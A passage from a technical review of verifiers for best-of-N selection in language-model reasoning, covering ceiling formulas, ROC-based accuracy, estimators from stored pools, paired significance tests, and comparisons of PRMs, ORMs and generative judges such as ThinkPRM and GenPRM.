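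(The formula counts a problem as lost if the verifier rejects every candidate. Best-of-N normally returns something anyway, and *T1* (2025), a paper on small models that verify with tools, treats that case separately. Here it adds less than 0.1 points at N = 8, though at N = 1 it is the difference between 27 and 30 percent.)

The limit is easier to read as odds. Among accepted solutions, the odds of right to wrong are

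$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

The verifier multiplies the generator's odds by t/f, which is 4.5 in the example. Halving f to 0.1 raises the limit from 66 to 79 percent, while raising t from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 68 percent. With many candidates, approving wrong solutions lowers accuracy far more than rejecting a few right ones, because the pool usually holds other right ones.

The same verifier also does much worse on hard problems. With t and f unchanged, the limit is 95 percent at p = 0.8 and 19 percent at p = 0.05. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice. The team grouped problems by how many attempts the generator needed before a verifier accepted one, and had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more often its accepted answer was wrong.

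Checking each solution several times raises the limit only if it raises t/f. Iyengar compared a single call to an LLM judge, chosen at random from eight, with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, so t/f fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't remove an error that most judges share. The effect on selection was negligible, between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7 percent, and selection improved by 4.8 points at N = 64.

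### Why graded scores can rise or fall with N

A PRM usually gives graded scores, and best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest one. As N grows, the winning score moves toward the top of the PRM's range. Iyengar proves that accuracy then approaches the fraction of solutions with the very highest scores that are correct. That fraction can be much higher or much lower than the fraction among all solutions the PRM rates well.

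Suppose two graded verifiers score solutions to the same problem, with p = 0.3. Each gives its top score to 2 percent of solutions, a middle score to 38 percent and a low score to 60 percent. One verifier's top 2 percent are all wrong, perhaps because they are fluent solutions that share a tempting mistake. The other's are all right. In both cases a twentieth of the low-scoring solutions are right, and the middle group contains the rest of the right ones. Selection accuracy, in percent, is then:

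| N | pass@N | Accept or reject (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) | Graded, top 2% wrong | Graded, top 2% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
| 16 | 99.7 | 65.8 | 51.4 | 75.2 |
| 64 | 100.0 | 65.9 | 19.5 | 90.6 |

The verifiers are almost indistinguishable at N = 2, where the pool rarely contains a top-scoring solution. At N = 64, 73 percent of pools contain at least one, and those few solutions determine most of the results.

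Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give an exact formula for this. They use the verifier's ROC curve, T(F), which is the share of right solutions above a score threshold when a share F of the wrong ones is also above it. For one problem,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \bigl[(1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))\bigr]^{N-1} dF.$$

The bracket is the probability that another candidate scores below a given wrong solution. Raising it to the power N − 1 gives the probability that the wrong solution outscores all the others, so the formula subtracts the total probability that a wrong solution is selected. With a perfect verifier, T(F) = 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to pass@N.

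Accuracy can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that solutions in some range of scores are correct less often than solutions in a lower range. Accuracy at small N also does not determine accuracy at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100 percent, and for any chosen N, there are two other verifiers with almost the same accuracy up to that N, but the accuracy of one eventually falls to 0 percent and that of the other rises to 100 percent.

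They also checked the formula on individual questions, with 1,000 sampled solutions for each. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers selected about equally well up to N = 3 and then diverged, as their ROC curves implied. The predictions were close to the measured accuracies throughout, but the ROC curves and the accuracies came from the same samples, so this check doesn't show how well the formula predicts accuracy on new data.

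Forecasting is harder because a small sample contains few of the highest scores. Iyengar used a few attempts per task to predict how well top-score selection would work for a coding agent. The prediction was 5 points too high when it used the observed spread of extreme scores, and 7 points too low when a bell curve replaced that spread.

### Only the order within a problem matters

A verifier reaches the ceiling if it ranks every right solution above every wrong one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove the general result, which also covers answers with graded quality. They call a reward model perfectly accurate if it orders every pair of answers to a prompt as the true reward does. The answer it scores highest among any N candidates then also has the highest true reward. No other model can select a better answer from the same candidates,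 so the perfectly accurate model does at least as well as any other when averaged over all possible pools.

Best-of-N selection depends only on how a verifier's scores rank the solutions to the same problem. A verifier that scores right solutions 0.51 and wrong ones 0.50 selects as well as one that scores them 0.99 and 0.01. The size of the scores does matter in a weighted vote, which adds them up. Selection never compares scores across problems, so being able to tell which problems are easy doesn't make a verifier better at it.

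This makes some common measures of a verifier misleading. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose the generator solves an easy problem 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, and a verifier scores every solution to the easy problem 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1. Across both problems its AUROC is 0.90, which looks excellent. Within each problem all the scores tie, so its selection accuracy is 50 percent, the same as picking at random. Iyengar found a smaller gap of this kind in a verifier for software fixes, whose AUROC was 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within a task.

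The optimality result doesn't require the verifier to check steps. A model that solved each problem itself and compared only final answers would rank perfectly if its own answers were always right. A flawless step checker can still score below pass@N if, on some problems, every candidate with the right answer reached it through mistakes that cancel out, as D does in the cookie problem.

Good selection also doesn't guarantee that a verifier is useful for training. Razin and colleagues made a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores differed very little between answers. It would be optimal for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models whose scores varied more.

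### Multiple choice inflates the ceiling

If a question has four options and the generator guesses at random, p is 0.25 and

$$\text{pass@}8 = 1 - 0.75^8 = 0.90.$$

If a generator guesses at random on four-option questions, perfect selection reaches 90 percent accuracy with eight candidates and 99 percent with sixteen. On yes-or-no questions, it reaches 99.6 percent with eight.

Suppose a generator always answers 40 percent of the questions correctly, with sound reasoning, and guesses on the rest. Picking a candidate at random gets 55 percent right, and pass@8 is 94 percent. The 39-point gap comes entirely from lucky guesses, so a verifier that checks reasoning steps could not close it. Every candidate is already right on the first 40 percent of questions, and no candidate contains sound reasoning on the rest. A verifier could close the gap only by working out the answers itself or by relying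 on some feature other than the reasoning that happens to correlate with right answers.

A guess is rarely right when a problem asks for a number or an expression, so guessing raises Pass@N much less on these problems than on multiple-choice ones. Pass@N therefore means different things for the two formats, and the ceiling it sets on best-of-N accuracy is hard to interpret for a benchmark that mixes them.

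### The share of the gap recovered

Random pick and pass@N mark the bottom and top of the range in which a useful verifier can land. One way to summarize a result is its position in that range:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{random}}.$$

A share of 0 means the verifier did no better than chance, 1 means it picked a correct solution whenever there was one, and a negative share means it did worse than chance. The best scorer on RGDT-Bench gained 9.92 of the 17.02 available points at N = 16, a share of 0.58.

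At N = 2 the share has a simple meaning. From the formula that Dorner and colleagues give for the gain from a second candidate, it works out for a single problem as

$$\text{share recovered at } N{=}2 \;=\; 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1.$$

The accept-or-reject verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.85, so it recovers 70 percent of the gap at N = 2, whatever the value of p.

At larger N, the share no longer depends only on the verifier. With p = 0.3, the same verifier recovers 54 percent of the gap at N = 8 and 51 percent in the limit, because the ceiling keeps rising after the verifier's accuracy has levelled off. The share also varies with difficulty. With identical error rates at N = 8, it is 44 percent if p = 0.1 and 74 percent if p = 0.8. Shares are therefore unsafe to compare across generators, benchmarks or values of N, although the main reason for calculating a share is to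 remove such differences.

The share is also unstable when the gap is small. If random pick gets 96 percent on 500 problems and pass@8 is 98 percent, the gap is ten problems, so one more or one fewer correct selection changes the share by 10 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses widen this gap and make a verifier look worse than it is.

Finally, the formula counts gains that need no verifier as part of the verifier's share. In the Qwen team's test on seven benchmarks, majority vote scored higher than all three PRMs, so it recovered a larger share of the gap than any of them. A verifier's share of 40 or 50 percent is hard to judge without the vote's share for comparison.

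### Measuring the whole curve from one pool

One stored pool of M solutions is enough to plot accuracy against the number of candidates, n, for every n up to M, so *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls sampling new solutions for each point "very wasteful". Each point is an average over all groups of n solutions in the pool, which can be computed without listing the groups.

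*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the formula. Sort the M solutions from the highest score to the lowest, and let correct_i be 1 if the solution at rank i is right and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy at } n = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{correct}_i \,\frac{\binom{M-i}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}.$$

There are $\binom{M}{n}$ possible groups of n solutions. The solution at rank i is selected from a group when the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the M − i solutions ranked below it, which can happen in $\binom{M-i}{n-1}$ ways. Dividing this count by the total number of groups gives the chance that the solution at rank i is selected.

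The five invented solutions to the cookie problem make a small example. A and D have the right answer. The PRM ranks them A, C, B, E, D, and the ORM ranks them B, A, D, C, E. At n = 2 there are ten possible pairs. A wins four of them under the PRM and D wins none, which gives 40 percent. Under the ORM, A wins three pairs and D wins two, which gives 50 percent. For each n, the results in percent are:

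| n | PRM | ORM | pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The ORM is better than the PRM at n = 2 because it ranks more of the right-wrong pairs correctly (four out of six, against three). At n = 5 it fails because it ranks a wrong solution first. Which verifier looks better in a comparison at a single n can therefore depend on the n chosen.

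*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explains that the estimator is unbiased because any group of n from the pool has the same distribution as n fresh candidates. Sorting puts solutions with tied scores in an arbitrary order, but replacing correct_i with the average for the tied group gives the average result of breaking ties at random.

The method also works for models that judge images or answers about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) uses it with 64 stored answers per question from a vision-language model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses it for a vision-language model that picks the best of up to 32 generated images.

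The averaging helps most when n is well below M. At n = M there is only one group, so the last point on the curve depends on a single draw for each problem. All the points are also computed from the same solutions, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the estimates are precise.

### How much of a difference could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the problems it could have contained. If a verifier's picks are right on a share a of Q problems, the standard error is

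$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{Q}}.$$

A score of 85 percent on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 82 to 88 percent. A score of 20 percent on 30 problems has a standard error of 7 points and an interval from about 6 to 34 percent. On the smaller set, one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Averaging over many groups of candidates from a large pool reduces the variation due to which candidates were drawn, but not the variation due to which problems are on the test.

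Comparing two verifiers on separate pools combines the sampling errors of both. If they score 85 and 83 percent on 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference.

Giving both verifiers the same pool can be much more precise. If every candidate for a problem is right, or every candidate is wrong, both verifiers get the same result and the problem adds no noise to the comparison. Suppose the candidates are all right on 350 of the 500 problems and all wrong on 50. The verifiers can then differ only on the remaining 100. If one verifier alone succeeds on b problems and the other alone on c, the standard error of the difference is

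$$\frac{1}{Q}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{Q}}.$$

With b = 20 and c = 10, the difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is 1.1 points instead of 2.3. This result is only suggestive, because if the verifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about one time in ten. The gain in precision depends on how often the verifiers agree. If they disagreed as often as these figures allow, with b = 35 and c = 25, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

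The calculation needs the result for each problem, which two published percentages don't provide. A team that has those results can also use a paired bootstrap, as Bhatnagar does. This method draws problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the two methods on the new set. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. Both methods must be scored on the same draw each time, because separate draws would lose the advantage of pairing.

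Pairing makes the comparison between verifiers more precise for one generator's candidates. A different generator makes different mistakes, so the ranking of the verifiers may change.

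## Experiments that compare verifiers on the same candidates

When several verifiers choose from the same stored solutions, the accuracy of a random pick, the accuracy of majority vote and pass@N are the same for all of them. Any difference in selection accuracy then comes from the verifier, its prompt or the rule that combines its step scores, not from a stronger generator.

Verifiers tested on the same candidates may still differ in size, in how much text they generate before judging, and in how closely their training data resembles the candidates. The comparison shows which verifier selects better from those candidates, but explaining why usually takes a second comparison in which the verifiers also share a base model or training data.

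### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team published a broad comparison of verifiers on the same candidates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks cover mathematics, and the seventh, MMLU STEM, contains multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the selected answer was correct.

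| Selector | MATH | OlympiadBench | MMLU STEM | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 (ceiling) | 92.0 | 59.6 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Majority vote | 87.1 | 44.4 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, judging steps | 86.0 | 46.2 | 70.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging steps | 85.6 | 43.4 | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, comparing pairs | 89.2 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, comparing pairs | 86.8 | 45.0 | 74.5 | 66.6 |
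| Qwen's trained PRM, 7B | 88.0 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen's trained PRM, 72B | 88.7 | 48.1 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen's trained ORM, 72B | 88.5 | 49.9 | 78.7 | 68.9 |

The comparison also included nine PRMs that are not in the table, seven from other teams and two that the Qwen team trained on public datasets. All nine averaged below majority vote, with scores from 61.6 to 64.9 percent. Seven beat majority vote on GSM8K, but it already scored 96.7 percent there and the ceiling was 98.1. None beat it on OlympiadBench, MMLU STEM, Minerva Math or a set of Chinese college entrance questions.

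Zhang and colleagues used the product rule for every PRM, but that doesn't seem to explain this result. They also tried the minimum and the last score. With the best of the three rules for each, Math-Shepherd's PRM and two others built by its method reached 64.5, 64.2 and 64.9 percent, still below the vote. The team recommends the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, as these three were, but it was not the best rule for any of them.

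The Qwen team's PRMs may have had an advantage because the 7B PRM started from the same model that wrote the candidates, and the team's training solutions came from the same family of models. The starting model alone can't account for the result, because the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's public data scored only 64.3 percent. Training on 860,000 of the team's own solutions with Monte Carlo labels gave 65.9 percent. The released 7B PRM, whose training data the team had filtered with a model judge, reached 67.6 percent. The amount of data changed along with the labels, so their effects are hard to separate.

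Increasing the PRM from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the average score across the seven benchmarks by 1.7 points. More than four fifths of that gain came from MMLU STEM (6.6 points) and Minerva Math (3.4), which draw heavily on university science. Scores on the other five benchmarks rose by at most 0.7 points, and one fell slightly. A larger model may find errors in reasoning more reliably, but it also stores more physics and chemistry, so it can more often identify the right answer without following the steps.

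The 72B PRM beat the 72B ORM by only 0.4 points on average across the seven benchmarks. The ORM was ahead on four of them, and the PRM's average lead came mainly from the same two science-heavy sets. On Minerva Math, the PRM led by nine problems out of 272. The two verifiers were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of step labels, but it does show that a verifier with no step scores can select about as well as the best PRM in the comparison.

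Pass@8, the upper limit for selecting among the eight candidates, was 8.5 points above majority vote. Even the 72B PRM scored only 3.1 points above majority vote.

### Comparing solutions instead of scoring steps

When the prompted judges in the table marked steps, a solution's score was the share of its steps marked correct. When the judges compared pairs of solutions, Zhang and colleagues ran a knockout tournament. The better solution in each pair advanced to the next round, so it took seven comparisons to reduce eight candidates to one.

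Both judges did better when they compared candidates in pairs. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, gained 2.3 points and matched the trained 7B PRM. On MATH, OlympiadBench and the Chinese entrance questions, it had the highest accuracy of any selector compared, ahead of both 72B verifiers. On MMLU STEM, it did not improve and stayed 3.3 points below majority vote.

A knockout often eliminates the right solution when few candidates are right. If only one of eight candidates is right and the judge picks a right solution over a wrong one 80 percent of the time, the right one wins all three rounds with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent. A right solution is more likely to win when several candidates are right, partly because a match between two of them always advances a right solution.

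Part of the tournament's gain may come from breaking ties rather than from comparing solutions. Candidates often tie when scored by their share of correct steps, while a tournament always picks a winner. Averaging several step-by-step checks would also have broken many of the ties. Testing this would have separated the benefit of seeing two solutions together from the benefit of a finer score, but the Qwen team didn't report such a test for the judges.

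GenSelect, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025, extends direct comparison from pairs to larger groups. A reasoning model reads several candidates together and names the best one. A successor from February 2026 trains a model for this task. Direct comparison is probably the main alternative to step scoring. It has the plausible advantage that the model can concentrate on the step where two solutions diverge.

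Group selection also shows the model all the candidates together, which a PRM never sees. A model that sees eight solutions can count how many reach each answer and pick the most common one without checking any of the solutions. A pairwise judge has much less opportunity to do this. Majority vote on the same candidates is therefore an essential baseline for group selection. Group selection also requires all the candidates to fit into one prompt, which is harder when each is thousands of tokens long.

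### ThinkPRM

ThinkPRM writes a critique of each step and then gives one verdict on the solution. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with two verifiers built on the same base model. These were the base model without further training, prompted as a judge, and the label-token PRM, which they call discriminative. The discriminative PRM was trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels, while ThinkPRM was trained on 8,000.

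| Test | Problems | Generator | ThinkPRM's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a subset | 100 | Qwen2.5-14B | Level with or above the label-token PRM at every N |
| AIME 2024, a competition | 30 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Above both verifiers and majority vote |
| GPQA-Diamond, physics | 86 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 points above the label-token PRM |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 200 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.5 points above the label-token PRM |
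| MATH-500, complete | 500 | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning at length | Above the baselines |

These results are impressive given how few labels ThinkPRM used, but some of the tests are small. The eight-point lead on the 86 physics questions is a difference of about seven questions. If ThinkPRM alone was right on 12 and the baseline alone on 5, two equally good verifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The programming lead is nine problems, and each AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

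Khalifa and colleagues use the term "best-of-N" for a weighted vote in every test except AIME. Weighted voting protects a weak verifier because, if the verifier gave every solution the same score, the result would be an ordinary majority vote, whereas plain best-of-N would pick at random. The Qwen comparison used plain best-of-N, so the nine earlier PRMs that lost to majority vote there had no such protection. ThinkPRM's lead over majority vote therefore measures something different from the Qwen PRMs' lead.

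The physics and programming tests measure how well a verifier trained only on mathematics works in other domains. The label-token PRM's performance dropped substantially on physics at N = 32, but ThinkPRM's did not. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that discriminative PRMs are fragile outside their training domain. Another explanation is that the label-token PRM had far more mathematics training, with 98,000 solutions compared with ThinkPRM's 1,000. When ThinkPRM was trained on 65,000 checks, its selection on MATH-500 improved but its results outside mathematics got worse. Testing a label-token PRM trained on as little data as ThinkPRM would help to separate the two explanations.

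On MATH-500, averaging four checks per solution improved selection modestly over using one. Eight checks were slightly better than four at small N and otherwise about the same. Longer checks also helped ThinkPRM detect errors. On 200 solutions from ProcessBench, its F1 score rose as it was made to recheck its work, and finished 15 points above the label-token PRM's. The prompted judge got worse after 16,000 tokens.

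Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkPRM with majority vote at equal total computation on MATH-500 and the physics questions. The two performed about equally at small budgets, and ThinkPRM performed clearly better at large ones. This is stronger evidence for the verifier than a comparison at equal N. Beyond some point, extra votes add little because the most common answer has stopped changing, so the computation is better spent on checking.

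The test with Qwen3-1.7B is the most relevant to current models, which reason at length before answering. ThinkPRM was trained only on short solutions, yet it selected better than the baselines did from Qwen3-1.7B's long ones. However, the test used only one small generator and MATH-500, where a verifier can now do little to improve strong models' accuracy.

### GenPRM

GenPRM generates an analysis and Python code for every step. Zhao and colleagues built its training set from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate up to 2,048 solutions per problem and QwQ-32B to generate the analyses and code. Filtering with a model judge removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 examples. They trained versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

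Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM on best-of-N selection with N from 1 to 256, using candidates generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. The benchmarks were MATH, Minerva Math, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The baselines included majority vote, several published PRMs and the direct generative PRM, which gives its label without an analysis. They found that GenPRM selected better than the baselines on all four benchmarks with the Qwen generator, and that its lead grew when they averaged four or eight checks.

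The direct generative PRM is the most informative of these baselines because it was trained on the same examples as GenPRM. Its lower selection accuracy therefore suggests that the written check itself helps, and not just better data. The published PRMs differ from GenPRM in too many ways to support that conclusion.

The Qwen generator also wrote the continuations used to estimate each step's chance of success for the training labels, so GenPRM might have learned to predict whether that particular model can finish a solution. This is less of a concern because GenPRM also selected well from Gemma's solutions. The competition sets are small, though, with 40 problems in AMC 2023 and 30 in AIME 2024, so a gap of one or two problems looks large on a plot.

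Averaging eight checks raised the 7B version's F1 score on ProcessBench from 75.2 to 80.5, and the 32B version's from 77.6 to 82.6. The 1.5B version improved from 66.6 to 74.4 on the MATH part of ProcessBench but fell from 52.8 to 51.3 on the GSM8K part. The drop would be expected if the small model repeats the same mistakes from one check to the next.

Zhao and colleagues compared GenPRM with majority voting on AMC 2023, counting the tokens used for verification. Generating more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using GenPRM when the token budget was small, but GenPRM worked better when the budget was large. Khalifa and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with ThinkPRM. The pattern is fairly credible because the two teams found it with different verifiers and generators.

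All of GenPRM's selection tests are in mathematics. Its method also depends on claims that code can test, so it would be difficult to apply to law or history.

### A test across 14 domains

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) dispute that PRMs are generally better than ORMs. They compared discriminative and generative versions of both, using the same base models. The discriminative PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score. The generative ORM writes out its verification and gives a verdict on the answer, while the generative PRM follows ThinkPRM's design.

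For the mathematics tests, the verifiers were trained on PRM800K and chose from 16 solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated for each GSM8K or MATH problem. The broader tests used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions in 14 domains, including law and health. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 128 solutions to each test question. The team repeated the test with 16 solutions from each of four other generators.

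| Verifier | Mathematics | 14 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Generative ORM | Best, by a small margin | Best |
| Generative PRM | Slightly behind the generative ORM | Not competitive |
| Discriminative PRM | Better than the discriminative ORM | About level with the discriminative ORM |
| Discriminative ORM | Worst; below majority vote with the 1.5B base model | About level with the discriminative PRM |

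In mathematics, as in most earlier work, verifiers did better when they wrote out a check, and step labels helped the discriminative verifiers. Outside mathematics, step labels no longer helped the discriminative verifiers, and the generative PRM did much worse than the others. The generative ORM did better than the others overall and not notably worse in any domain. The pattern was the same with the other generators.

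Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, label noise and solution length.

People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled those for MMLU-Pro. The model was given the right answer and asked to find the first bad step. It was also told to count a step as bad if it was off-topic or hard to verify, so the labels mix correctness with clarity. Labels for an ORM require only the stored answer, which leaves much less room for label noise.

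To test the effect of random label noise, the team randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative PRM got much worse at judging solutions, while the generative PRM was fairly robust. Random noise can therefore help explain why the discriminative PRM lost its advantage, but not why the generative PRM collapsed.

To explain this, the team points to how they filtered the training data. As in ThinkPRM's training, they kept a written check only if its step verdicts matched the labels. Long solutions give the verdicts and labels more chances to disagree, so the filter removed a disproportionate number of them. On MMLU-Pro, it left the generative PRM with 94,156 training checks, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM. The team measured the mismatch in solution length between training and test data with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which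 one set of lengths would have to shift to match the other. It was 0.5 for the generative ORM's data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. The generative PRM also tended to do worst compared with majority vote in the domains with the largest mismatch (a correlation of −0.625).

**Solution length.** A step checker has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct steps and a single rejection fails the solution, it passes 90 percent of correct five-step solutions but only 67 percent of correct twenty-step ones.

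Lee and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let Δ be the logarithm of the verifier's score minus the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is right. If the score is a product of T step scores, Δ is a sum of T errors. Suppose that each error has a variance of at least σ², and that errors on different steps cancel only to a limited extent, measured by γ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \geq (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T.$$

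The expected squared error of a PRM therefore grows at least linearly with the number of steps, T. For an ORM, the team proves a bound that doesn't depend on T.

The theorem provides weaker support than it appears to. The team assumes that the noise in the ORM's single score doesn't depend on solution length, so the ORM's bound doesn't either. An ORM that scores long solutions less reliably would break that assumption. The proof also uses the product of step scores, while the experiments used the minimum step score for the discriminative PRM and a final verdict for the generative one. Finally, best-of-N depends only on how solutions to the same problem are ranked, and an error in the score may not change that ranking.

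The measurements are more persuasive, but only for the generative PRM. Both types of PRM got worse relative to the ORMs at judging individual solutions as the number of steps grew. For selection, the team correlated each domain's average number of steps with the verifier's gain over majority vote. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM, −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, 0.399 for the generative ORM and 0.316 for the discriminative ORM. With 14 domains, a correlation is unlikely to arise by chance only if it is beyond about ±0.53, and only the generative PRM's is that strong.

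### Whether the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the tests compared different verifiers. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a generative PRM, ThinkPRM, can beat a label-token PRM and a prompted judge, but they didn't compare it with a generative ORM in best-of-N. Lee and colleagues did make that comparison in mathematics, and the generative ORM was only slightly better.

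In a related test, Khalifa and colleagues trained one version of their verifier on checks whose step verdicts matched the step labels, and another on checks whose final verdict matched the outcome. The first version was clearly better, even though it had half as many training examples. But they used the verifiers to guide a search, where scores for unfinished solutions determine which ones to continue. A verifier trained to judge steps should have an advantage there, but that advantage may not carry over to best-of-N, where every solution is complete and the final answer is available.

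The results differ more sharply outside mathematics. ThinkPRM did better than the label-token PRM on physics and programming, while the 14-domain study found the generative PRM uncompetitive. However, the training conditions were very different. ThinkPRM was trained on human step labels in mathematics and then tested on new subjects. The generative PRM in the 14-domain study was trained on model-made labels, after a filter had removed many of the long solutions. Lee and colleagues also report limiting sequences to 650 tokens in the multi-domain tests. If the limit covers the written check, it would rule out checks as long as most of ThinkPRM's.

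The test questions may also favour ORMs. With ten options per question, sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 81 percent of the time, so some candidates will have the right answer without sound reasoning. An ORM learns to accept these candidates, while an accurate step checker should reject them, which would lower its score.

The same issue affects a test that Lee and colleagues present as a failure of PRMs. About 15 percent of the ProcessBench solutions they used contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. The PRMs were particularly poor at accepting these solutions, and the larger PRMs were worse than the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues describe them as solutions that recover from an earlier error. Rejecting a solution that corrects its mistake is a real failure, but a step checker should reject a solution in which two errors cancel out. The test counts both rejections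 as mistakes because it scores verifiers against the final answer, as best-of-N does.

The prompt for the generative ORM tells it to verify the solution "step by step" before grading it, although it was not trained on step labels. The 14-domain result is therefore not evidence against checking steps. Lee and colleagues also replaced all but the final step of solutions with steps from other solutions. The ORMs got much worse, which suggests that they use the reasoning as well as the answer, although such scrambled solutions are unlike anything in their training data.

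The study is therefore best read as evidence that noisy step labels can produce a worse verifier than outcome labels. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative PRM for short solutions with clean labels when speed matters, and a generative ORM for long solutions or mixed subjects. A more decisive test would give both generative verifiers the same human-labelled solutions from several domains and the same token limit, then have them select from one pool of long solutions.

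## Experiments that change the number of candidates or the generator

A verifier can beat majority vote on one generator's solutions and do worse than it on another's, and its lead can shrink or grow with the number of candidates (N). Several teams have shown how much a best-of-N score depends on the candidate pool by keeping their verifiers fixed and varying the generator, N, or both.

### The same verifiers with other generators

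Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team repeated their best-of-8 test with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a generator ten times the size of the first. They also tested their ORM on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the same seven benchmarks.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-7B (general) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 (ceiling) | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
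| Majority vote | 62.5 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen's trained PRM, 7B | – | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen's trained PRM, 72B | – | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen's trained ORM, 72B | 66.5 | 68.9 | 70.8 |

The 7B PRM beat the vote by 1.4 points with the 7B mathematics generator but trailed it by 0.3 points with the 72B one. The ORM beat the vote by 4.0 points with the general-purpose generator and by 0.6 points with the largest generator.

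With a 72B generator, the 7B PRM beat majority voting on five of the seven benchmarks but trailed it by 8.5 points on MMLU STEM. Without MMLU STEM, the PRM would have led by 1.0 points on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 7B PRM has trouble supervising a 72B generator, but the separate benchmark results suggest that the trouble is mainly on MMLU STEM.

On MMLU STEM, the vote's accuracy rose from 61.9 to 73.8 to 84.9 percent across the three generators, presumably because the better generators have more scientific knowledge. The ORM's accuracy rose only from 75.6 to 78.7 to 80.1 percent, so it went from 13.7 points ahead of the vote to 4.8 points behind. The ORM seems to contribute its own knowledge of the subject, which helps only as long as that knowledge exceeds the generator's.

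A new generator can also change which verifier does better. On MMLU STEM, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B was 5.2 points behind Qwen's 7B PRM with the 7B mathematics generator and 8.2 points ahead with the 72B one. The advantage of comparing solutions in pairs also depended on the generator. With the larger generator, QwQ-32B-Preview still selected better by comparing pairs than by marking steps (70.3 percent against 68.9), but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct now selected worse by comparing pairs (67.7 against 69.0).

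### Sixty-four candidates instead of eight

Zhang and colleagues also drew 64 solutions per problem from the 7B mathematics generator.

| Selector | Minerva Math | Chinese entrance questions | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@64 (ceiling) | 56.6 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 96.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 | 76.3 |
| Majority vote | 34.6 | 73.8 | 51.1 | 84.2 | 16.7 | 77.5 | 56.3 |
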